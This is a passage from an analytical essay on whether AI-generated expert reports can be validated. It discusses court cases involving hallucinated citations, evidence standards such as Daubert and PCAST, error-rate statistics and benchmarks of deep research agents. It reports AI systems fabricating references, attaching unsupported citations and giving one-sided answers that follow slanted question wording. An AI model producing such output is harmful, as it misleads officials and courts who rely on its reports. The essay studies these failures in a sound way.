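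Judge Laura Provinzino accepted that the mistake was innocent and did not object to the use of AI for research, but she refused to consider Hancock's testimony or let the state file a corrected version. She declined to fully review his method because the dispute was at an early stage, with looser rules of evidence. She excluded the testimony because he had lost credibility. Hancock stood by every claim in the declaration, but she reasoned that even if he was right, the court could no longer trust what he had signed under penalty of perjury. The state lost little, since she admitted a similar declaration by another professor and, as Brewster points out, ruled for the state on the injunction.

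An expert's declaration in *Concord v. Anthropic* contained a citation error made by AI, though the expert had not used AI for the citation. Music publishers had sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wanted records of how Claude responded to requests about song lyrics. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, submitted a declaration about how large a sample would be enough. One of her lawyers explained the error in Dukanovic (2025), *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*. A colleague had found a real statistics article through Google as additional support for Chen's opinion on the margin of error, and Dukanovic asked Claude to format the reference. Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. The lawyers clicked on the link, read the article and corrected the page numbers, but didn't notice that the title and authors were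 wrong.

Dukanovic was defending her own firm's mistake, but the judge accepted that the article existed and that a person had found it. In her May 2025 order, which Drug and Device Law Blog quotes at length, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen called the error serious, though less so than it had first appeared. She struck the paragraph containing the false citation. She also found that the error weakened the credibility of the whole declaration, and she considered this when deciding on the sample. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen strikes part of Anthropic’s Olivia Chen’s declaration* (2025) reports that the publishers had asked for 25 million records and Anthropic had offered one million. The judge ordered five million, but it is impossible to tell how much the lost credibility added to that number.

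*LeDoux v. Outliers, Inc* (2026), also spelled LeDouxx, had the worst outcome for the party that hired the expert. A nurse claimed that the US Army had court-martialled her after she took tainted dietary supplements. In February 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington ordered her lawyer to explain dozens of false citations and quotations. Reports by two of her experts, James Kababick and Ronald Shippee, cited the same articles with the same errors. One reference to a real article on drug testing had the wrong author, journal and year, and part of the title was wrong too. Two scientists working separately are very unlikely to make identical mistakes like these. The court suspected that the lawyer had been so involved in drafting the reports that the experts were no longer independent.

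That month the lawyer "vehemently" denied using AI, according to Law360's *LeDoux v. Outliers Inc et al* (2026). She later conceded that she had helped prepare the expert reports and that two AI tools had generated the false citations. In July the judge fined her $3,000. NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026) reports that she must also now certify in every filing in the case that she has checked all citations herself.

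On 18 August the court excluded an expert whose report the lawyer had filed to keep the case from being dismissed. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* says the judge relied on Rule 702, the federal rule that requires expert testimony to be reliable, and found that the false citations made the expert's opinions inherently unreliable. She also borrowed Provinzino's words about shattered credibility. The false citations therefore counted against both the expert's honesty or care and the opinion itself. Without the expert, the nurse did not have enough evidence to go to trial, so the judge permanently dismissed her claims.

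Invented references show that nobody checked them and are a good reason to suspect the rest of a report, but they do not prove that a chemist's reading of a laboratory result is wrong. The official in the blood-pressure case judged the references separately from the analysis and kept an expert with ten faulty references, while Hancock lost his entire testimony over three. The cases were at different stages and the witnesses had done different things, but an expert who submits a false citation cannot yet predict the penalty.

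### What a signature adds

If the professor signs the review, the ministry gets a qualified person who can take an oath, answer questions and pay damages, but how useful her answers are depends on what she did before signing.

In the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency lender Celsius, an expert submitted a 172-page report that an AI system had written within 72 hours. He estimated that people would have needed more than 1,000 hours to write it. Drug and Device Law Blog recounts that he had not reviewed the report's sources and took longer to read it than the system took to generate it. The judge excluded the report as unreliable in 2023, even though the expert had directed the work and signed it. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools*, a case about a hammer, the expert wrote his report from decades of experience and only then asked ChatGPT about the best way to attach the hammer's head. Greenberg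 Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* notes that the court let him testify because he had reached his conclusions before using ChatGPT.

Most signed AI reports probably fall between these two. The professor may have read every trial the model found but never searched for the ones it missed. She could then defend each sentence in the review but not the choice of trials.

A signature can also hide who did the work. In *LeDoux*, a lawyer helped to prepare two specialists' reports using tools that she later said she did not understand. Both reports cited the same research, which readers might have taken as independent agreement.

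Signing a report surely makes some experts check it more carefully, because they know they will take the blame for errors. Their reports never appear in court rulings about false citations, so the known cases underestimate this effect. But Hancock submitted false citations even though he had about as much reason to be careful as an expert can have. He specialised in misinformation and signed under penalty of perjury, and opposing lawyers were certain to read his footnotes. Deloitte's name on the Australian welfare review did not keep invented books out of the report, though it helped the government recover part of the fee.

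Removing the signature would leave the ministry with nobody to question. A proposed federal rule of evidence would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system when someone offers AI output without an expert witness. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* says the rule could not take effect before December 2029.

The ministry could check whether the recommendation is the professor's own opinion by asking her to work without the model for an afternoon. She should be able to explain how she looked for missing trials, recalculate the main figure from the original data, and hand over the prompts and outputs. If she can, the opinion is hers and she can defend it under questioning. Otherwise, her signature is mainly useful for assigning blame if the report is wrong.

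## How is expert opinion validated, and can an AI system's be?

Even if the professor can defend the review as her own opinion, the ministry won't know how often professors, or the systems they use, get such questions wrong. To find out, someone has to test the expert or the system on many cases with known answers and count the mistakes. American courts have moved towards asking for this kind of evidence, though they still admit testimony from many experts without it.

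### What American courts require

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court told federal judges to make sure that scientific testimony is reliable before admitting it. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, lists the factors that a judge can consider:

- whether anyone can test the technique
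- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people apply it
- how far the relevant scientific community accepts it

In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on industrial chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice had received massive doses. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between it and the data is too wide, and that an expert's assurance alone is not enough to connect the two. The ministry's review has a similar gap between its city-hospital trials and its nationwide recommendation.

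*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty of screening testimony to experts who rely on technical skill or experience. The expert in that case was an engineer who had examined a burst tyre by sight and touch. Judges can choose the *Daubert* factors that suit the field, so they do not always ask for an error rate.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the main requirements. *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023) requires whoever offers an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions: the expert's knowledge will help the court, the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same conditions to AI output offered without an expert witness.

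The current wording about the expert's opinion in Federal Rule of Evidence 702 dates from December 2023. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), written by the drafting committee's reporter, explains that many courts had left juries to weigh thin data or a misapplied method, when the judge should have decided whether to admit the testimony. The rule previously required the expert to have applied the method reliably, and it now also requires the judge to check that the opinion itself goes no further than the method allows. A fingerprint examiner who follows every step correctly but claims a zero error rate should fail this test. The committee's note adds that judges should, where possible, receive an estimate of the method's error rate before admitting forensic testimony.

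### Foundational validity and validity as applied

The amendment began when a co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists and engineers that advised President Obama, phoned the reporter. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) examined methods for deciding whether two samples, such as two fingerprints, have the same source. It distinguished between foundational validity and validity as applied. Foundational validity requires evidence that a method gives accurate results, with a known error rate, under conditions like those of its intended use. Validity as applied also requires evidence that someone carried out the method properly in the case at hand.

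A laboratory with an excellent DNA method can still mix up two samples. Careful work can't make up for a method that does not work, and PCAST put bitemark comparison in this category. For the ministry, evidence of foundational validity would be test results showing how often agents of this kind miss or misreport trials, though good results would not show that the agent opened the right pages this time. Evidence of validity as applied would include the trace of the searches behind this particular review, but even a complete trace would not show how often the method fails.

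PCAST would not accept experience as a substitute for testing such methods. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit had testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, because the bureau had made 11 million identifications and knew of only one mistake. That figure is valid only if every mistake was discovered. When researchers tested fingerprint examiners on prints from known people, the false positive rate could have been as high as 1 in 306 in one study and 1 in 18 in another. An AI developer makes the same mistake as the FBI if it infers that its system is accurate because it receives few complaints.

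The FBI (2016) objected that PCAST had made up its own criteria for validity without showing that scientists widely accept them. The details of the criteria are debatable, such as how many separate studies a method needs. But it is hard to see how anyone could learn a method's error rate without comparing its answers with the correct ones, and the FBI's own laboratory had already run studies that did this.

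### A test of firearms examiners

*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) describes a large test of this kind. The researchers, who work at the FBI Laboratory, recruited 173 examiners from 41 states. In each comparison, an examiner received one bullet or cartridge case of unknown origin and two fired from a single gun, and had to decide whether the same gun had fired all three. About a third of the sets were true matches. The researchers knew the right answers, but the examiners and the staff who dealt with them did not.

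The examiners made 8,640 comparisons. Monson and colleagues estimated the false positive rate, for matching items from different guns, at 0.66 per cent for bullets and 0.93 per cent for cartridge cases. The false negative rates, for wrongly ruling out the right gun, were 2.87 and 1.87 per cent respectively. Four in five examiners made no errors with bullets, but the worst wrongly matched 4 of 18 sets from different guns. The average is therefore a poor guide to any one witness, which is why PCAST wants regular tests of each examiner as well.

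These rates could be too high or too low for ordinary casework. Monson and colleagues chose guns and ammunition that make comparison difficult, which would push the rates up. But the examiners were volunteers who knew they were in a study, and the many who dropped out because of the workload may have been less careful. Both would make the group look better than the profession as a whole.

The bigger dispute is over the answer "inconclusive", which examiners gave in about 46 per cent of the comparisons that count towards the results. They gave it for 65 per cent of the bullet sets from different guns but only 20 per cent of the matching ones. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* describes how researchers have recalculated error rates by treating all such answers as correct or all as wrong. The counts that Monson and colleagues published allow the same exercise for false positives:

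| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Bullets | Cartridge cases |
|---|---|---|
| In the total, but not as errors | 0.70% | 0.92% |
| Left out completely | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Counted as errors | 66% | 51% |

The first row uses Monson and colleagues' method, before a statistical adjustment for differences between examiners. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, defend the same approach in a handwriting study, arguing that inconclusive answers, which are not counted as errors, are not counted as correct either. *A call for open science in forensics* objects that each examiner sets a personal threshold for calling a comparison inconclusive, which partly determines the measured error rate.

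PCAST would use the second row, because a jury usually hears from examiners who reached a conclusion. It gives the example of a hypothetical method that produces 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false matches in 1,000 tests. If the inconclusive answers are counted in the total, as in the first row, the error rate is 1 per cent, even though every conclusion the method reached was wrong.

The third row seems too harsh, because some bullets carry too few marks for anyone to decide. *Blind testing in firearms* compares an inconclusive result to the detection limit of a toxicology test, but adds that it may also hide an error. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, distinguish whether the examiner followed the procedure from how well the method separates matches and non-matches. By that distinction, an examiner can be right to answer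 "inconclusive" even when the method is of little use to a suspect whose gun did not fire the bullet. A court should see the full counts, because no single percentage covers both points.

### What the same test requires of an AI system

"Review the evidence on heart monitors" is too vague a task to score. A narrower task would be to decide whether a trial report supports a particular sentence in the review. The system could answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". As with the firearms examiners, testers should publish the count of each answer, because otherwise a developer could lower the error rate by making the system answer "cannot tell" in difficult cases.

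The test cases have to resemble the ministry's own. If its reviews rely on small regional studies and scanned reports, a test on famous trials in leading journals is inadequate. Specialists should settle the right answers before the test, and the system should have no access to those answers. PCAST would also require the testers to fix the design in advance and have no stake in the result.

The testers examine a combination of a model version, a prompt, settings and tools such as a search engine. Changing any of these can change the answers, so they must record them all and keep them fixed.

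Repeated runs show what kind of errors the system makes. If it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, it might have a one-in-ten chance of failing on every case, or it might always fail on the same tenth of cases. The ministry could catch many errors of the first kind by running the question again and comparing answers, but this would not help with the second kind. When the judge in *Weber* got three slightly different figures from Copilot, he learned something about its consistency but little about its accuracy.

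The last requirement is a measure of calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the statement proves right. If a system is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the statements it makes with 80 per cent confidence are true. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, a theoretical proposal for applying Daubert and Rule 702 to companies' AI systems, recommends a standard measure called expected calibration error. Testers sort the statements into groups by stated confidence and calculate

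ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

where *n*ₖ is the number of statements in group *k* and *n* is the total. Suppose the agent makes 100 statements with 90 per cent confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 with 60 per cent confidence, of which 60 are right. The error is half of 0.10 plus half of zero, or 0.05. That looks small, but the agent is overconfident in exactly the statements that an official would be most likely to rely on, so the ministry should ask for the figures for each group as well.

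### What 300 clean cases show

Suppose the agent gets all 300 test cases right. Its true error rate is probably not zero, because a system that fails once in 1,000 cases would usually pass this test too. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of getting *n* independent cases right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

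The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 cases without an error, the exact bound is 0.99 per cent, so the developer can claim an error rate under 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A system with an error rate of 1 per cent or more would have less than a 5 per cent chance of getting all 300 cases right. PCAST gives bounds of 3.0 per cent for 100 tests without an error and 26 per cent for ten. For ten tests, the shortcut of 3/*n* gives 30 per cent, which is a little too high.

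A single error in the 300 cases would raise the upper bound on the error rate to about 1.6 per cent, and a claim of less than one error in 1,000 needs about 3,000 error-free cases. The bound also depends on the formula used. Hoeffding's inequality, one of those Perrier suggests, works for many kinds of score but is much more cautious here, giving about 7 per cent for 300 error-free cases. Perrier also allows bounds designed for counts of right and wrong answers, which suit this test better.

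The cases must be independent. Asking thirty questions about each of ten trials would not give the ministry 300 independent cases, because one misread table could make all thirty answers about a trial wrong. Running ten questions thirty times each would not give it 300 independent cases either.

An error rate under 1 per cent can still give a long report a substantial chance of containing an error. If each of the review's forty references independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent. A supplier should therefore state whether its rate applies to a sentence, a reference or a whole report.

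### When the result no longer applies

An AI developer can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. The 300 clean cases then describe a system the ministry no longer uses. Even if the model stays the same, the search engine may start returning different pages. The supplier should repeat the test after every significant change, preferably with new cases. If developers keep adjusting the prompt until the system passes, the bound is no longer valid. If 20 versions each have a true error rate of 1 per cent and each is tested on 300 new cases, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one will make no errors.

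A method can also be valid for some cases and not for others. PCAST found good evidence for certain computer programs that analyse DNA mixtures, but only for mixtures from three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 per cent of the DNA. Suppose an AI system's error rate is 0.5 per cent on trials in major journals and 10 per cent on regional reports. If 95 per cent of the test cases come from major journals, the overall error rate is just under 1 per cent. If half of the ministry's sources are regional reports, the rate will be more than 5 per cent, although the system has not changed. Perrier recommends testing that matches the intended use, for example by keeping later data out of the material developers use to build the system.

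Test answers may have been in the model's training text. A model that has memorized the conclusions of a famous heart failure trial can answer questions about it without reading the article it has been given, but it can't do that with a trial published last week. Recent cases help, though an agent with web access may still find the answers online. Unpublished cases are safer, but outsiders can't check the answers until the testers release them, and after that the cases are no longer secret.

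Some questions have no agreed answer. Whether the ministry should pay for heart monitors depends partly on what else it could do with the money. Testers could ask ten cardiologists and measure how often the agent agrees with the majority, but the majority may be wrong. Similarly, PCAST gave little weight to bitemark examiners' defense of their own method.

### Can anyone validate a whole report?

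There is a serious argument that open-ended reports cannot be validated as a class. In an addendum, PCAST (2017) stressed that it had looked only at methods for comparing features. Every test case for those methods has a true answer, such as whether a given gun fired the bullet. Reports on heart monitors, prisons and fisheries answer different questions, so an average error rate across them would do little to predict the reliability of the next report. A score would also have to include omissions and misleading emphasis, for which nobody has a complete list of right answers. Later events seldom show whether a report was right, since readmissions that fall after the ministry funds the monitors might have fallen anyway.

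Most reports by human experts also lack a measured error rate. Nobody has measured how often cardiologists' ten-page policy reviews are wrong, and PCAST itself accepts that a surgeon may be able to judge another surgeon's conduct from experience. The lack of an error rate is therefore not enough reason to reject AI reports while accepting human ones. But cross-examination works better on a surgeon than on an AI system, and the AI system is much cheaper to test. Both are good reasons to ask for more test evidence about the AI system.

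The main reply to the argument is that a report consists of smaller tasks, many of which have right answers. Testers can check whether the references exist, whether they support the sentences that cite them and whether the agent copied the figures correctly. They can also test for some omissions by choosing a topic on which specialists have already assembled a complete list of trials and counting how many the agent misses. PCAST allows this step-by-step approach for methods with precisely defined steps, but requires tests of the whole process when the steps depend on an examiner's judgement. Much of what a language model does is closer to such judgement than to a precisely defined step.

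Perrier proposes a formula for combining the error rates of retrieval, generation and verification:

total error = 1 − (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂)(1 − *e*₃)

With error rates of 5, 3 and 2 per cent, the formula gives a 9.7 per cent chance that at least one step fails. It assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful when an early mistake in the agent's notes affects everything after it. Even if the errors are linked, the chance cannot exceed the sum of the three rates, which is 10 per cent. The formula may even overstate the risk, since a good verification step could correct an earlier mistake.

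However, the total covers only the steps that somebody thought to measure. The agent could get every reference and figure right and still recommend the monitors for districts unlike those in the trials. Testers could add a task on whether findings apply in new settings, using past schemes that succeeded in one place and failed in another. Well-documented examples are much scarcer than references to check, and even if the agent made no errors in 30 cases, the upper bound on its error rate for that task would still be almost 10 per cent.

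The reply therefore works for references, figures and literature searches, where a supplier can reasonably promise a measured error rate. It does not work for the recommendation, which depends on local conditions and on how the ministry values the alternatives. The ministry would still need a cardiologist to explain why the trial results should hold outside the city hospitals, and an official to decide whether the benefit is worth the money.

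## How often are the sources and figures in AI reports wrong?

Several research groups have measured errors in references and figures, usually by giving AI systems a fixed set of questions and checking the resulting reports. Their percentages are easy to misread because "accuracy" can mean that the cited source exists, that it supports the claim, or that the claim is true.

A claim can be false even when its citation is accurate. Suppose the ministry's review claims that home monitoring cuts readmissions by a fifth and cites a real trial that found this, but later and larger trials found no effect. A true claim can also come with an invented reference.

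### Does the source exist?

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tried to open every web address in the answers ten AI systems gave to 100 research questions. If a page did not load, they looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They classed an address with an archived copy as stale, because the page had once existed, and an address without one as fabricated.

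By this method, the share of fabricated addresses ranged from 3.0 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search to 13.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research. OpenAI Deep Research fabricated 3.5 per cent of its addresses, though another 6.6 per cent were stale. Rao and colleagues also report that deep research agents fabricate more than ordinary models with a search tool, but they tested only two such agents, and nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses came from Gemini.

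They describe their rates as lower bounds, which is doubtful because a real page that the archive never copied would count as fabricated, making the rates too high. A fabricated web address also doesn't always mean a fabricated work, because a model can garble the address of a real trial. The reverse happened in *Concord v. Anthropic*, where a citation's link worked but its title and authors were wrong.

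In a second test, Rao and colleagues put questions from 32 fields to newer models and counted all the web addresses that did not load, whether stale or fabricated. The rate was 9.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 4.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's rate was 17.4 per cent on healthcare questions and 4.0 per cent on mathematics questions. A health ministry should therefore ask for figures from its own field.

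This fault is fairly easy to correct. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program, urlhealth, that runs the same checks, and let three models use it to test and replace their own addresses. The share that did not load fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10 to 20 per cent of addresses, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the check but kept proposing addresses that had already failed it. A model could also get a perfect result by citing irrelevant pages, because the result shows only that the pages load.

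### Does the source support the claim?

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI research tools on 100 questions written by experienced specialists in 22 fields. Du and colleagues used one language model to pair each statement in a report with its cited page and judge whether the page supported it. In the first half of 2025, the page supported the statement in 90 per cent of pairs for Perplexity Deep Research, 84 per cent for Grok Deeper Search, 81 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research and 78 per cent for OpenAI Deep Research.

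Long reports can contain many bad citations even at these rates. Gemini's reports had 111 supported citations on average, which implies about 25 unsupported ones, while Perplexity's had 31 supported and three or four unsupported. Rao and colleagues add that such tests assume the cited pages can be opened. If the tests exclude dead links, Gemini's 81 per cent support rate applies only to the 81.5 per cent of its addresses that load. Roughly 66 per cent of its citations would then lead to a page that loads and supports the claim.

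Support was much weaker in a later test by researchers at the accounting firm PwC. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports with the same search tools. For the commercial models, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent of pages were on the right topic. But the cited page supported the specific facts in only 77 per cent of cases for Claude Opus 4.5, 54 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, 49 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 48 per cent for GPT-5.4. The researchers call this "factual accuracy", but they checked only whether the cited page supported each claim, not whether the claim was true.

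The counting rule probably lowers the scores. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the model took from elsewhere. This is strict, but an official reading the passage would probably make the same assumption.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, support fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect the models mix up their sources when they have too much material. They tested this on only two models, but a supplier that advertises 150 searches per report should have to show that the extra searches help.

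These tests start from the citations, so they may miss sentences that have none. Hirsch and colleagues started from the sentences that need a source and measured the share that had adequate support, which is called citation recall. On 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench, recall was 59 per cent for AI-Q, 29 per cent for MS-Agent and 7 per cent for TrajectoryKit, all open-source systems. On a larger set of questions, AI-Q's recall was 65 per cent, but its precision, which scores only the citations it gave, was 88 per cent. Its supplier could truthfully advertise the higher figure even though about a third of the sentences that need a source lacked adequate support.

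Hirsch and colleagues also traced each error in the final report to the component that introduced it. In AI-Q, 85 per cent came from the orchestrator, which assembles the report. The researcher component made mistakes more often, in 71 per cent of its sampled sentences compared with 31 per cent for the orchestrator, but many of its faulty notes presumably never reached the report. About 70 per cent of the orchestrator's errors were missing or incomplete citations, and the rest were hallucinations. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall by five percentage points. Giving it extracts from the original pages instead of the researcher's notes worked equally well.

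### Unsupported and one-sided answers

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested several AI search and deep research products by running 303 questions through their public websites. It measured the share of relevant statements in the answers that were not supported by any of the listed sources. As of 27 August 2025, that share was 12.5 per cent for GPT-5's deep research mode, 54 per cent for Gemini's, 75 per cent for You.com's, 90 per cent for Microsoft Copilot's Think Deeper and 97.5 per cent for Perplexity's.

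The figure for Perplexity is hard to reconcile with its 90 per cent in DeepResearch Bench. Part of the gap arises because Narayanan Venkit and colleagues included statements without citations. But they also found that 58 per cent of Perplexity's citations were accurate, which is odd if its sources supported almost none of its relevant statements. They used GPT-5 as the judge, and its scores correlated only moderately with those of human checkers (0.62). GPT-5 also gave the best result to a product built on GPT-5, and Onweller and colleagues note that language models used as judges can favour their own output.

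All these studies relied on automated judges. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that even the best published claim checkers score only about 80 per cent against human labels. If a judge wrongly rejected a fifth of supported claims, a report with perfect citations would score 80 per cent. Small differences between systems' scores therefore mean little, and some of the measured errors are the judge's own mistakes.

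Narayanan Venkit and colleagues included 168 debate questions with slanted wording, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" They called an answer one-sided if it contained no statements for the proposition or none against it. That was true of 55 per cent of answers from GPT-5's deep research mode, 63 per cent from Perplexity's and You.com's, 80 per cent from Gemini's and 95 per cent from Copilot's. GPT-5 sometimes gave opposite one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same question. An official who asks why monitoring works could therefore get a well-sourced case for it, while a colleague who asks why it fails could get an equally well-sourced case against it, and a check of the citations would find nothing wrong with either.

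### Is the claim true?

Truth is the hardest of the three to measure, because the checker has to look beyond the cited page. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) sorts statements into right, wrong and unknown. OpenAI Deep Research averaged 46 statements per report, of which 35 (76 per cent) were right, 2.7 (5.9 per cent) were wrong and 8.2 were unknown. *ReportBench* (2025) gives the same product a factual accuracy of 96 per cent. The two results are closer than they appear, because most of the statements that *DeepResearchEval* did not count as right were unknown rather than wrong.

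The table compares three products on all three measurements. The figures for fabricated addresses come from Rao and colleagues, those for supported citations from Du and colleagues, and those in the last two columns from *DeepResearchEval*.

| Deep research product | Fabricated addresses | Supported citations | Statements right | Statements wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 78% | 76% | 5.9% |
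| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 81% | 77% | 4.8% |
| Perplexity | no figure | 90% | 59% | 14.8% |

Perplexity has the best citations and the most false statements, while Gemini has the most fabricated web addresses and the fewest false statements. These results are compatible because a system can accurately quote an unreliable website, or state a well-known fact and attach a bad link to it. However, the questions and probably the product versions differed between the studies, and *DRBench Pro* (2026) warns against comparing benchmarks without allowing for such differences.

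*DREAM* (2026) found a similar split within a single benchmark. Tongyi Deep Research, an open-source agent, scored 1 out of 100 for citation integrity because it rarely tied its claims to specific sources. It still scored higher than LangChain's agent on factuality, 55 to 45. But without sources, an official has no quick way to tell which of its claims are true.

*DRACO* (2026) scores reports on accuracy, citations, completeness and presentation. Its tasks come from user requests to Perplexity Deep Research, and graders score each task against its own list of criteria. Perplexity created the benchmark, and its own product came first. According to Rao and colleagues, the best system reached only 65 per cent for citation quality. Steel.dev, which tracks such results, lists overall scores of 47 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search and 42 per cent for a version of OpenAI Deep Research.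 Reports also lose points for what they leave out, so an overall score of 47 per cent does not mean that 53 per cent of the claims are false.

### Do newer models make fewer errors?

The studies of complete reports used models from before mid-2026, so the evidence on later models comes from narrower tasks. Vectara, which sells AI software for searching and answering questions about documents, publishes a leaderboard of how often models add unsupported material when they summarise a document. The model is given the document, so a bad search cannot be the cause. A faithful summary of a false article counts as correct, so the leaderboard also measures whether the source supports the claims rather than whether they are true.

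According to Hobbs and Hinson, Vectara's leaderboard of 22 October 2026 showed hallucination rates between 6.5 and 19.2 per cent for the latest models from Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a lower rate than any of them, at 5.6 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1 per cent, compared with 7.0 per cent for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Vectara has a commercial interest in the problem, and so do Hobbs and Hinson, whose company makes a claim checker. The scoring is automated, and *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which presents a new scoring method for a Vectara leaderboard, acknowledges that existing detectors have limitations. Still, a ministry can't assume that upgrading to the latest model will make its summaries more faithful.

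Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested what models do when the right source is missing. Each item was a passage from an American court opinion with the description of an earlier ruling removed, and the model had to choose the missing description from a list. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct description with a similar one from another case, making "none of these" the right answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose correctly in 88 per cent of the items that kept the correct description, but still picked a description in 38 per cent of those that didn't. That was the lowest rate among the six text-generating models, which included Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-4o mini, the oldest, picked a description in 86 per cent of the items that had no correct one.

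Demir used small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, and larger ones may do better. But research agents often can't find a source that addresses the exact question. If no trial has tested monitors in remote districts, the agent should say so, but it may instead cite the closest trial it found. This kind of error already reaches courts. Demir notes that 933 of the 2,203 cases in Charlotin's database involve a real authority that does not support the point it was cited for.

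### From claims to whole reports

Suppose 2 per cent of an agent's claims are wrong and its report contains 60 claims. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70

or about 70 per cent, and the average report has 1.2 errors. The assumed 2 per cent is generous. With the 46 statements and 5.9 per cent error rate that *DeepResearchEval* found for OpenAI Deep Research, the same formula gives 94 per cent.

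In practice the errors are not independent, because several claims may rely on one misread source. Hirsch and colleagues describe a searcher that invented a claim, which the researcher and the orchestrator then repeated accurately. Suppose the 60 claims rest on ten sources, six claims to each, and misreading a source makes all six of its claims wrong. If the agent misreads 2 per cent of sources, 2 per cent of claims are still wrong on average, but only 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, of reports contain an error. The ministry would see fewer reports with errors than if the errors were independent, but those reports would contain many more errors each, about 6.6 on average.

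Error rates also vary by subject. If half of the ministry's reports are on topics where the agent makes no mistakes and half are on difficult topics where 4 per cent of claims are wrong, the overall rate is again 2 per cent. About 46 per cent of all reports would contain an error, including almost all of those on difficult topics. The 70 per cent figure is therefore a useful warning about long reports, but it does not give the chance of an error in any particular report.

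The formula also gives every error the same weight. A misspelt author's name in the ministry's review would do no harm, but if monitoring costs 400 euros a month rather than 40, the recommendation may no longer hold. The recommendation depends on perhaps five of the 60 claims, including the fall in readmissions, how long it lasts and the cost. If each has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong and errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the five is wrong is just under 10 per cent. But the error rate for such claims could well be higher than average, because they tend to be precise figures. In TrajectoryKit's reports, Hirsch and colleagues repeatedly found invented statistics attributed to real sources. An official with an hour to spare should check those five claims against the original trials before sampling the rest.

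### How do human reports compare?

Very few studies score human-written reports the same way as AI reports, so nobody can say whether an AI report has more wrong references than a typical consultant's. DeepResearch Bench, by Du and colleagues, has no human baseline. They recruited more than 70 people with relevant expertise to grade AI reports, but not to write reports for comparison, and they used reports from Gemini as the standard of quality.

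The existing figures for human writers measure something other than fabrication. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that more than 70 per cent of the web addresses in the *Harvard Law Review* no longer work. Most of those pages disappeared after publication, so the figure doesn't measure how often law professors invent sources. It does show that a dead link alone is poor evidence of fabrication.

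For a fair comparison, specialists would have to answer the same questions as the agents, and checkers would have to score both sets of reports without knowing who wrote them. Current automated checks would put the specialists at a disadvantage. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues left out about 15 per cent of the pages in their study because they could not read them, and some of those were behind paywalls. A cardiologist is likely to cite more subscription journals and printed books than an agent that can use only what it finds online. People with library access would have to check those references by hand.

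## How can a report mislead when nobody means it to?

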